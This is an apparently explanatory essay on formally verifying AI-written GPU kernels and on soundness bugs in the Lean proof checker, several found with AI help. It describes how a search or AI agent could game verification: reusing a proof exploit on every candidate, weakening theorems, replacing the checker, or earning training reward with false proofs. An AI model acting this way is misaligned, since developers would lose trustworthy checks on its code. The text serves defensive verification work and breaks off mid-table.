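When a candidate triggers an alarm, the reviewer should first find out what work it skips and whether the result depends on that work. The GELU kernel skips writing intermediate results to memory, which is harmless. The averaging kernel's speed has an equally good explanation, since a correct version could skip the same intermediate table. But the kernel uses the wrong labels, an error unrelated to its speed. The reviewer therefore has to check the formula even after finding a legitimate reason for the speedup.

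## Proving equivalence, and what the theorem covers

Reviewers and tests can both miss an error in a kernel's formula, but a proof can cover every input. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq are programs that check each step of a formal proof and reject the proof if any step fails. Few developers could show by testing that their check is strict enough for a large search. A check that requires a proof can be strict enough, but only for the exact statement proved.

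### Where overflow breaks a simple rewrite

Multiplying a number by two in binary puts a zero on the end, just as multiplying by ten does in decimal. Optimisers therefore often replace x × 2 with x << 1, which shifts every bit one place to the left and fills the gap with a zero. Shifting is simpler than multiplying, so it is faster on many processors.

Suppose x is an 8-bit whole number, from 0 to 255, and b is its leftmost bit, which is 1 when x is 128 or more. The shift pushes b out of the number, which removes 256 from the result. Eight-bit multiplication overflows at the same point and loses the same amount:

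```
x << 1  =  2x − 256 × b
x × 2   =  2x − 256 × b
```

The results agree for all 256 values of x, and the same argument works for numbers of any width. But if the reference version stores its result in 16 bits, which leaves room for the full product, the order of operations matters. A correct candidate copies x into 16 bits before shifting it, while an incorrect one shifts x first.

| x | Reference version | Copies, then shifts | Shifts, then copies |
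|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 127 | 254 | 254 | 254 |
| 128 | 256 | 256 | 0 |
| 200 | 400 | 400 | 144 |

The careless version is wrong for half of all inputs, yet it passes every test on values below 128. A proof could also miss the error if it treats x as a whole number with no size limit. A shift always doubles such a number, so the careless version would be equivalent. Every step of that proof would be valid, but the program's numbers do have a size limit.

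### Rules, optimisers and single rewrites

A developer can prove each rewrite rule correct, prove the whole optimiser correct, or prove each finished rewrite correct.

A proved rule takes almost no work to reuse. Once someone has proved that the shift is correct when the result has the same width as x, the optimiser only has to check the width each time. Someone also has to prove or trust the code that applies the rules. No list of arithmetic rules, however, will turn insertion sort into merge sort.

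A proof of the whole optimiser covers everything it will ever produce:

```
for every program s:   if compile(s) = t, then t behaves as s does
```

The best-known example is CompCert, a compiler for the C language. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes in verifying large software. Verifying it took a lot of work. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. CompCert's theorem covers only its own translations, so it can't certify a kernel that a language model wrote, and nobody knows how to prove that a language model always writes equivalent code.

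Translation validation, a method from the late 1990s, checks each optimised program against the original instead of proving the optimiser correct. The optimiser can then be anything, including a language model, because an incorrect rewrite fails to get a proof.

| What the developer proves | Cost | Correct rewrites that it misses or refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Each rewrite rule | One proof per rule, then almost nothing per use | Any that the rules can't produce |
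| The whole optimiser | A very large proof, with more work after each change to the optimiser | Any that the optimiser can't find |
| Each finished rewrite | A new proof attempt for every candidate | Any for which the prover finds no proof |

Only the last approach suits a loop in which a language model writes whole candidates. It is harder to apply to GPU kernels than to ordinary compilers, because the reference version is usually a few lines of PyTorch, while the candidate may be hundreds of lines of low-level code structured quite differently.

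### ProofWright and LARK

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write proofs about AI-written kernels for the first level of KernelBench. Its verifier, VerCors, tracks each thread's permission to use memory. A thread needs a whole permission to write to a location and a fraction of one to read it. The permissions for a location never add up to more than one, so no thread can write to it while another thread is using it. ProofWright established memory and thread safety for 74% of the kernels, adding about three minutes per kernel on average. It established that the output was correct for only 14% of the kernels.

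A year later, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, proved equivalence for a much wider range of kernels. For a kernel K and a PyTorch reference S, LARK's theorem has this form:

```
for every allowed input x, and every starting memory that holds x:
    K finishes without a fault, and
    the output area of memory then holds S(x)
```

The theorem covers "every starting memory", which rules out one of the tricks that defeat tests. The empty sorting function passed because the right answer was already in memory, but it would fail here because memory could also hold something else. The theorem also guarantees that the kernel finishes.

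The proof has four steps.

1. A fixed translator turns the kernel into Lean data. A smaller program then turns the data back into text, which must match the original kernel byte for byte.
2. Lean checks a proof that no thread writes to a location that another thread uses in the same phase. This step comes first because LARK's model runs the threads one after another, while the hardware runs them together. The two give the same result only if the threads don't interfere.
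3. An AI agent divides the long list of instructions into segments, such as a loop that repeats one step 16 times, and proves that the divided version does the same as the original.
4. Agents prove that the segments together compute what the PyTorch reference computes.

Agents write most of this, but Lean checks it, so an agent's mistake leads to a failed proof. In one example from the paper, a kernel's threads copy parts of two matrices into shared memory and multiply them, but the kernel lacks an instruction to wait before the next copy. One thread can then overwrite numbers that another is still reading. The kernel may pass every test, because the reads may always finish in time on a particular processor. LARK rejects the kernel and reports two conflicting threads and the memory cell where they conflict.

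Zhang, Nie and colleagues asked four models to verify the same twelve single-operation kernels in each of three languages: CUDA, Nvidia's lower-level PTX, and AMD's HIP.

| Model | Proved in PTX | Proved in CUDA | Proved in HIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

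Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five of the harder kernels, which combine several operations, and GLM 5.3 proved one. All the models worked on the same kernels, so the table also gives a rare direct measurement of false rejections. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed to prove nine of the PTX kernels correct, but GLM 5.3 proved seven of them. At least seven of DeepSeek's rejections were therefore false, and better proving skill was enough to remove them.

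The 17 PTX kernels proved equivalent were also fast. On average, they ran 5.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch and 2.6 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's compiler, although the tasks were small and took at most about 11 microseconds each.

GLM 5.3 spent about $73 for each kernel it proved, so attempting every candidate in a search of 1,000 would cost tens of thousands of dollars. A developer would do better to test all the candidates and then try to prove the survivors, starting with the fastest. If a proof fails, the developer can safely move on to the next candidate, because a sound proof check never passes a candidate that violates the theorem, however many are submitted. Moving on was risky when the second check was another imperfect test.

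Zhang, Nie and colleagues also tried LARK on ten kernels from published software for running and training language models. Nine passed. LARK rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel, because it lets one thread read a cell while another is writing to it. LARK rejects any interference of this kind, even though this kernel discards the value it read and its output is still right. The kernel passed after a one-line change removed the extra read. All ten kernels had to be adapted before they could be checked, so none of the proofs covers the code exactly as published. In nine of the ten, the changes affected what the kernel computes. For example, some read a 64-bit position as a 32-bit one, which is harmless at the sizes tested but could be wrong at much larger ones.

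LARK's success rates are not directly comparable with ProofWright's 14%, because the kernels differ and LARK used newer models. ProofWright also proves equivalence only for kernels in which each thread produces one output from the matching inputs, and people have to prepare the kernels and check some of the model's annotations by hand. In LARK, people check the definitions for each language once, before it processes any kernel. But unlike LARK, ProofWright covers the danger of a kernel writing outside the memory allocated to it. LARK models memory as unlimited, so a kernel could do this and still satisfy the theorem.

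### Exact numbers and rounded ones

LARK's theorem is about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, while the hardware rounds after almost every operation. This helps with matrix multiplication, because real numbers can be added in any order, so LARK accepts the reordering that makes parallel kernels fast. But it also accepts formulas that work badly on a computer, such as subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. This equals the variance over the real numbers, but it caused large rounding errors in one KernelBench kernel. For this reason, LARK reports the result of an ordinary numerical test beside each theorem.

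*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) instead proved equivalence for 32-bit numbers as the hardware stores them. Lean rejected one kernel, written by Claude Opus 5, that applied ReLU by replacing any number less than zero with zero. This method is right for every real number, but computers also have a negative zero. Negative zero is not less than zero, so the kernel returned it unchanged where the reference version returned ordinary zero. The difference can matter later, because dividing 1 by ordinary zero gives plus infinity, while dividing it by negative zero gives minus infinity.

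Opus then changed the test to "less than or equal to zero". This version matches the reference on every input, but the prover couldn't find a proof and rejected it too. A third version passed. In another case, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote a softmax kernel using a library function that ignores NaN when finding a row's largest number, while the reference passes NaN on. The check rejected all five of Terra's attempts for this fault, which many of the 2,638 audited kernels shared.

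On 30 KernelBench problems, Opus 5 wrote kernels with proofs of equivalence for all 30, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so for 18. Each model proved thread safety for 23 kernels. Both proofs succeeded for 22 of Opus's kernels and 11 of GPT's. Browne and colleagues ran each model once, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

Like any check for identical bits, these proofs rule out the faster orders of addition, and Browne and colleagues were not trying to write fast kernels. A useful middle course is to prove a limit on the error. When a program adds n numbers in any order, a standard result gives approximately

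```
|computed sum − exact sum|  ≤  (n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)
```

where u is the largest relative error from one rounding, about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. For 1,024 numbers, the error is at most about 0.00006 times the sum of their sizes. A theorem of this kind would accept a reordered sum. For the variance kernel, the limit would grow with the mean of the squares instead of the variance, which would warn the developer that the formula is unsafe for large inputs. LARK proves no such limits.

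### The trusted base

A proof means what the developer thinks it means only if several other things are right. Together they form the trusted base.

- *The specification.* Someone has to express the reference version in the language of the proof. AI agents wrote LARK's Lean versions of the PyTorch references, and a program compared them with the originals on random inputs, so that link depends on testing.
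- *The conditions of use.* LARK's theorem assumes that the calling program puts each input in the right place and keeps the memory areas apart. A caller that breaks these conditions gets no guarantee.
- *The model of the language and hardware.* Zhang, Nie and colleagues compared their definition of each instruction with a real graphics processor. This exposed a mistake in which they had defined an instruction as eˣ when it calculates 2ˣ. Before the correction, Lean could have accepted a proof about a kernel that gave the wrong answer on every real machine.
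- *The path from the proof to the running program.* This includes translators, compilers, and the runtime, which is the supporting code that manages memory and files while a program runs. The Ethereum Foundation lists such steps among the assumptions behind a set of Lean proofs about a virtual machine, along with the theorem statements themselves.
- *The proof checker.* A fault in its core, the proof kernel, could let a false theorem through. Browne and colleagues also trust the results of an automatic solver called cvc5.

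Even a team that has proved a great deal can find it hard to check that its proofs apply to the running program. FlashProve is an Anthropic prototype that gives users a cryptographic proof of which language model produced a reply. It exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean, and running code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team doesn't promise that the three match, so someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper and the code by hand.

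More proof can shrink the trusted base. *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025), from the non-profit chip developer lowRISC, describes a proof that a processor design performs the same memory operations that its official instruction specification prescribes for any stream of instructions. Software proofs that rely on that specification no longer have to assume that the design follows it. They still have to assume that the specification describes what programmers need and that the manufactured chip matches the design.

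### Two flaws around a verified program

A test of lean-zip shows how such assumptions fail in practice. Ten AI agents wrote this compression program in Lean and proved it correct. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

```
decompress(compress(data))  =  data
```

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes removing the theorems and documentation from lean-zip and asking Claude to attack the remaining code. The programmer worried that Claude might give up early if it knew the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed software many varied inputs to try to make it fail. After about 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but two flaws around it.

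One was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. The largest 64-bit number is 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the size stated in a file is that number, the sum overflows and the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. It then tries to read up to the full amount into that space and can overwrite the memory beyond it. As in the careless shift, the calculation is right for whole numbers but wrong for numbers of fixed width. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, so any program that used the same function could have it, verified or not.

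The other flaw was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives. If a 156-byte file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the real size of the file. No theorem covered lean-zip's archive code, so the crash didn't contradict anything the agents had proved.

The theorem about compression is also weaker than it may look. It would hold for two functions that return their input unchanged and so compress nothing. It describes only data that the program itself has compressed, so it doesn't cover the file an attacker would send, which would be made some other way.

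*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* compares the case with Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with random C programs. In a 2011 study, Yang and colleagues used it to test CompCert and found bugs in the unverified front end, which reads the source code, but none in the verified optimisation passes. In both cases, the faults found were in code next to the proved code. For a self-optimising program, the obvious places to keep testing are therefore the code that calls a verified kernel and the runtime under it.

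### The 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced a much larger project. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude took existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries and turned them into formal specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls a library, would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and wrote a new proof for the corrected version.

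The work exposed hundreds of errors. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, so ordinary fuzzing was very unlikely to trigger it.

The proofs are about machine code, the instructions that the processor runs. This removes the compiler from the trusted base, because a compiler error would show up in the code that Claude had to prove safe. But the guarantee has several limits:

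- It applies to programs for RISC-V processors, and only to those that use a single thread and include all their library code in one file. Someone who compiles the same library for a laptop gets different machine code, which the proof doesn't cover.
- It assumes a simulated Linux environment.
- By Anthropic's account, a typical theorem covers inputs only up to a set size.
- It rules out crashes such as memory errors, and does not show that the output is right.

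The last limit matters most here because the empty sorting function never crashes, so it could pass a check of this kind. The project is strong evidence that AI can produce many useful proofs about real software, but a self-optimising program would need theorems that compare the new code with the old.

### Cheap proofs and hard specifications

For decades, the main argument against proof was the labor it required. Anthropic notes that verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to change this, because a model can propose any number of bad proofs without doing harm and the checker will reject them. In *lf-lean*, Theorem used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean, with about two person-days of human work. By the company's own estimate, doing so by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. However,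 the textbook's statements were already in a formal language, so the AI did not have to decide what they should be.

If proofs become easy to produce, the quality of the specification becomes the main limit. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by trying to argue informally that the code was correct. It found eight when given only the code, and all 21 when researchers also stated the rule the code was supposed to follow. Ordinary code review improved from 11 to 20 with the same help. The model could usually reason about the code well enough but lacked a statement of the code's purpose.

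For a self-optimising program, the reference version already provides most of the specification. The theorem doesn't need to define "sorted" if it requires the new sorting routine to produce the same output as the old one. Someone still has to decide what "the same output" means.

The search exploits whatever the theorem doesn't cover, just as it exploits a bug in a test. LARK, for instance, treats certain fast, approximate instructions as exact. If a loop kept the fastest kernel with a LARK proof, it would tend to choose those instructions wherever they saved time, and only the numerical test run alongside the proof could catch the lost precision. A stronger prover wouldn't help, because the proof would already be valid.

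This problem is worse when an agent writes the theorem as well as the proof, because it could add a condition that excludes the difficult inputs or change the program until the proof is easy. Zhang, Nie and colleagues cite audits of Lean benchmarks that found theorems with missing conditions and theorems that were trivially true, and a study in which models asked to annotate a program altered it instead. LARK generates its theorem from the task's description, and the agents that write the proofs can't change it. A developer of a self-optimising program can do the same by setting the theorem before the search starts and rejecting any candidate that comes with a different one.

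## When the proof checker itself is wrong

Setting the theorem in advance does not help if the proof checker will accept a proof of anything. A bug in most parts of a proof assistant should only make a correct proof fail, because the proof kernel still checks the finished proof. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several ways to get false theorems past Lean's kernel, which LARK relies on.

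### One false theorem proves all the others

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false statement. If a bug lets through even one false statement, such as 0 = 1, every other false statement can follow. Suppose the reference version returns r for some input and the candidate returns p. A computer stores both outputs as bits, so each is also a whole number written in binary. Someone with an accepted proof that 0 = 1 can then write:

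```
p  =  r + (p − r) × 1
   =  r + (p − r) × 0      (because 1 = 0)
   =  r
```

The argument works for any input and any pair of programs that finish, so it would also prove that the empty function sorts lists.

Most faulty tests accept only some wrong programs. KernelBench's ReLU test, for example, missed mistakes with negative numbers but could still catch many others. A soundness bug in a proof checker can let any wrong program through, because the false proof doesn't have to depend on what the program does.

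The bug doesn't make the checker accept every proof, however. A proof with an accidental mistake will usually still fail, because it doesn't contain the unusual construction that triggers the bug. Finding that construction may take a lot of work, but reusing it takes almost none, so an AI agent that found it could attach it to every later candidate. A loop that keeps the fastest candidate with an accepted proof would then end with the empty function, just as it did with the faulty sorting check.

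### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's proof kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

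The proof exploited a bug. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true, and reported the bug as issue 14576. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote the developers' account of what happened, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Lean users can define new types of data, and one definition can refer to another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. For such a definition, the proof kernel generates a helper definition and checks the helper. The kernel dropped any argument that the helper didn't need before checking it. A nonsensical argument could therefore remain in the original definition, and a proof could use it to reach a contradiction. Lean's logic forbids such arguments, so the mistake was in the kernel's code, not in the theory.

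Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the bug, because Lean's front end, which translates the source for the proof kernel, also checks these arguments. Its check was stricter than the kernel's, even though the kernel is the trusted part and the front end is not. The false proof used a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file, to send the definition straight to the kernel.

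Nanoda did check the argument that Lean's proof kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression picked one field out of a record, nanoda didn't verify the name of the record's type. The proof put such an expression exactly where Lean's kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean repair, suggested that both bugs were found then because models had become good enough to find them.

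The developers pushed a repair one hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day. The release notes from Lean (2026) warn that the bug could yield a proof of any theorem, and that it also worked against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted authors. The fault existed before July. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, part of a public site that runs many Lean checkers on the same valid and invalid proofs, shows that the older version 4.28.0 also accepts the false proof. A self-optimising program that had installed code based on such a proof would still be running that code after the repair.

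### A cache that changed the answer

Another fault in Lean's proof kernel came from storing past answers, the same technique that can be a proper modification of an ordinary program.

The proof kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its comparison never equates expressions that differ, but it sometimes misses a real equality. It could therefore confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to confirm that A equals C. The store of past successes grouped all three together, so once the first two comparisons had succeeded, the comparison of A with C could succeed as well.

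In practice this happened only if A and C also had the same hash, a short number calculated from an expression to make comparisons fast. When two hashes differed, the kernel normally assumed the expressions did too, and didn't look in the store. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a false proof with expressions chosen so that their hashes match in one stage of the kernel and differ in a later one. The two stages then get different answers to the same question, and the kernel builds a rule that contradicts its own stated type, which lets the proof reach `False`.

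The cache was almost certainly there for speed, since the kernel could have repeated each comparison instead. The developers evidently wanted to keep that benefit, because their repair was a simpler cache that stores the answer for each pair separately (Lean, 2026, notes for version 4.33.1).

The fault was therefore a failed optimisation of the checker itself. The old cache made the result of a comparison depend on earlier comparisons, so the cached version was not equivalent to the uncached one. A test that compared the two versions on one pair at a time, starting with an empty cache each time, would have found no difference, however many pairs it tried. Running the same proof kernel again in a separate process would not have caught the false proof either, because affected versions made the same mistake when they reread it.

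### A checker that compared rules with themselves

Nanoda once had a fault much like the one in the sorting check. An exported Lean proof includes rules for calculating with each type of data. A checker should work out its own version of these rules from the type's definition and compare it with the imported rules. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, a checker that compares the imported rules with themselves will accept any rules.

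The test supplies a wrong rule for the natural numbers. Lean checkers have built-in arithmetic for specific numbers such as 2 and 3, and this still gives the right answers. When a number is unknown, they use the wrong rule instead. The two methods disagree, and the test uses the disagreement to prove `False`. The Nanoda checker accepted this proof until the fault was repaired, while Lean's official proof kernel rejects it.

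The Arena also runs a program that accepts every proof and another that rejects every proof, and a useful set of tests has to show that both are faulty.

### What the AI searches found

A few days before the Collatz proof appeared, Lean's developers fixed a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the proof kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, much as a GPU kernel running in the harness's process can alter the expected answer.

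The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve changes to make checking safer. Five fix known soundness faults and another fixes a possible one. Two of the five known faults, including the Collatz bug, could let comparator accept a false proof. Version 4.33.1, released eleven days later, fixed the cache fault and one more logical fault, along with problems in the software that the proof kernel relies on. In total, seven known soundness faults were fixed in about a month, and AI models helped to find or exploit at least four of them.

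Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the cache fault using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two exploits for it. In the other August fault, the proof kernel could incorrectly determine whether an expression was a proposition, and OpenAI's models also used this fault to generate a false proof. The first repair missed a second copy of the same code in another file.

| Fault | What could still reject a false proof |
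|---|---|
| A value that refers to a variable outside it (Hulin's bug) | A recheck in a separate process |
| Unchecked argument (the Collatz bug) | An up-to-date version of nanoda |
| Answers that depend on the cache | nanoda |
| Misjudged propositions | Probably lean4lean, a checker written in Lean; nanoda accepted the false proof |
| Overflow of a 32-bit counter in Lean's runtime, on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | nanoda, which does not use that runtime |
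| Errors in old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers | A checker that does not use GMP |

No single checker in the table catches every bug. Nanoda missed the misjudged propositions, and lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its developers had copied the design of the affected part from the official proof kernel.

These counts don't show how many faults remain. Several of the repairs concern the same complicated part of the proof kernel, which handles new data types. People examined that part more closely after the first discovery. The summer's finds could mean that the developers have fixed most of the bugs there, or that models will keep finding more as they improve.

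A proof checker can accept a false proof even when its kernel has no fault. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a very short "proof" of the theorem in Lean. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Its logical definition returns an empty text if the requested position is far beyond the end, but the faster compiled version returned the whole text. The proof used both versions to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's theorem followed from that contradiction. As in a faulty rewrite, the fast version did not match its reference version, and Lean had allowed proofs to rely on it.

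Trail of Bits exposed the trick by listing the proof's axioms, the statements it uses without proving them. Lean has three standard axioms, and this proof had a fourth, which stated that the compiled code's result was correct. Listing the axioms would not have exposed the Collatz bug, because a proof that exploits the proof kernel directly needs no extra axiom.

### How much a second checker adds

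Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated. An invalid proof then gets past both about once in a million:

```
Unrelated errors:                           1/1,000 × 1/1,000  =  1/1,000,000
Second checker shares a tenth of errors:    1/1,000 × 1/10     =  1/10,000   (approximately)
```

In the second line, the second checker repeats one in ten of the first one's errors, which makes the pair a hundred times less reliable than if their errors were independent. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason for confidence, that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. That is a fair expectation, but the misjudged propositions got past both Lean's proof kernel and nanoda. Checkers can also be less independent than their number suggests. Lean4lean copied part of the official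 design, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* explicitly states that kiota, a Rust checker in the Arena, is not a modified copy of nanoda.

The figure of one in 1,000 is hard to establish. The current table in the Lean Kernel Arena has 97 invalid proofs, and nanoda rejects them all. By the bound for passed tests, that would only put the error rate below about 3%, and the true rate could be higher, because anyone writing a checker can adjust it until it passes.

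More importantly, the multiplication applies only to invalid proofs that arise by chance. A search can look for a proof that defeats both checkers. Such a proof needs two bugs that fit together, because each checker would reject a separate exploit meant for the other. In the Collatz proof, for example, an expression that nanoda misread was hidden in a place that Lean's proof kernel ignored.

An invented example gives a sense of the odds. Suppose that any bug in one checker has a 10% chance of fitting with any given bug in another, and that a combination of three bugs from three checkers has a 1% chance of working. A search that can find every bug then succeeds with these probabilities:

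| Undiscovered bugs in each checker | Two checkers | Three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 34% | 8% |
| 5 | 93% | 72% |

Two checkers with five bugs each have 25 possible pairs of bugs, and the search succeeds if it can exploit any one pair. Adding a third checker helps less than cutting the number of bugs in each of the first two from five to two. These numbers are far less reassuring than one in a million, although a single checker with one exploitable bug would fail every time against the same search.

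Requiring every checker to agree also means rejecting some valid proofs. Nanoda accepts 148 of the 150 valid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena. The Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a checker written entirely by AI agents that accepts only 116, mostly because it declines or fails to finish the others. The Arena also records two errors by this checker on invalid proofs, even though its description calls it sound by construction in what it accepts. A developer gains little by adding checkers of this quality.

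### The argument over remedies

De Moura's answer to the July bug was to keep using independent checkers and keep them up to date. The false proof had relied on two distinct bugs in two programs, and the current nanoda would have rejected it. Slides from Lean (2026), presented the month before, also argued that disagreements between independent checkers expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. Comparing checkers is a good way to find bugs, because developers can run them on large numbers of proofs and investigate each disagreement. It gives less assurance about a single proof written by an agent that knows which checkers will be used.

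Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post prompted by the Collatz proof, asks why Lean's proof kernel contains so much. HOL Light, another proof assistant, has a kernel of about 500 lines, with no special rules for recursive data types. Code outside the kernel has to build them from simpler rules, and the kernel checks each step, so a mistake in that code produces an error message instead of a false theorem. The Collatz bug and the cache exploits both involved the rules for data types in Lean's kernel, which is good evidence for keeping such rules out of the kernel.

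Lean's larger proof kernel is useful because it can run recursive functions itself, and many users want proofs that also contain working programs. In a smaller system, long calculations need many more explicit steps, which could be a burden for proofs about GPU kernels with long lists of instructions. A small proof kernel can also be wrong, and Machine Logic acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, a rival to Lean. A smaller proof kernel wouldn't have prevented the errors in the GMP arithmetic library.

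As a compromise, Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates Lean's data types into simpler ones and checks the translation, so Lean can keep its present design while a second program avoids the complicated rules. It caught both of the OpenAI agent's cache exploits.

Other people who work on formal verification object that Lean was not designed to resist an adversary. Mathematicians wanted a flexible tool, so Lean lets a file change the language's notation, run arbitrary code, and redefine what the word "theorem" does. A human author has little reason to abuse this. But AI companies can train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and an exploit earns the same reward as a real proof. Observers outside OpenAI have wondered whether its models found all their bugs in deliberate searches or came across some during this kind of training.

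Two such specialists have bet $256 on whether this will fool experts. One expects that, within a year, an AI-written proof of an important result will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone finds the flaw. The other expects more soundness bugs but thinks exploits will look suspicious to people who know Lean well. The definition in the Collatz proof, for instance, causes an error when someone writes it as ordinary Lean code.

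That second argument gives little reassurance about a self-optimising program. Experts will gather to examine a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but nobody will spend two days checking a proof that a slightly faster sorting routine is correct. A developer who wants that kind of scrutiny has to build it into the automatic check.

### How to recheck a proof

The confirmation of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is the most thorough recheck so far of a proof that nobody could read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof described as verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*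 reports them: Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

The statement was easy to check because the definition takes one line and was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the other checks, which ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* summarises. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the five main theorems relied only on the three standard axioms. A rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file exactly. Comparator confirmed that the proof was of the intended statement.

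The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release. They ran several checkers on an exported copy that contained no code to execute, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. Two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. ENTER.CO credits nanoda with the same guarantee, but the communities claim it only for the other two. The guarantee still depends on the compiler and hardware, so it made sense to use ordinary checkers as well. Nanoda took only 28 minutes with 80 parallel threads.

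A developer can apply the same method to a proof that a candidate rewrite is equivalent to its reference version:

1. A person reads the theorem statement and every definition it uses, before the search begins. This takes longer than it did for the Riemann hypothesis, because the definitions for a GPU kernel include a model of the hardware.

2. A separate, isolated process builds the proof and exports it as plain data. Comparator, which Lean launched in June 2026, automates this step. The agent's own code must never run in the process that makes the decision.

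3. The check compares the exported theorem with the approved one and lists the axioms. It rejects any proof that uses more than the three standard axioms, which would have stopped the false proof of Fermat's theorem.

4. At least two checkers, and preferably three, read the exported data in processes of their own. They should differ in their design, programming language and arithmetic library. Lean's official proof kernel, nanoda and con-leche would be a reasonable choice. If a checker crashes, runs out of time or declines to answer, the program keeps its old code.

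5. The developer keeps the checkers up to date and runs every new version on the Arena's invalid proofs before relying on it. Updates should come from a source that the agents can't alter, because replacing the checker would be easier than finding a bug in it.

6. If the checkers disagree, a person finds out why before the search continues, since one of them is probably wrong and the agent may try the same proof again with another candidate.

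7. The developer stores the exported proof of every rewrite that goes into use. When someone discovers a soundness bug, the repaired checkers can then reread all the old proofs and identify any code that should never have been accepted.

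## When the program may rewrite its own checker

A repaired checker can catch old mistakes only if the program still runs it. In a program that optimises all of its own code, the check is also code to speed up, and it often takes much of the running time. Suppose the sorting check tests merge sort against insertion sort, the reference version, on 100 random lists of 1,000 items. The sorting takes about 26 million comparisons, and insertion sort makes 97% of them. Storing the expected results would avoid nearly all of that work for later candidates without changing any verdict, but a check that accepts everything without running anything would be even faster.

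### How one false acceptance disables later checks

Suppose the programmer has repaired the sorting check so that it rejects the empty function. The program also has a second check, which decides whether a proposed sorting check may replace the current one. This second check runs both sorting checks on the same sorting routines and should compare their verdicts, but the programmer has copied the old typo into it, so it compares the proposed check's verdicts with themselves.

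| Step | Proposal | Code that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace insertion sort with the empty function | Repaired sorting check | Rejected |
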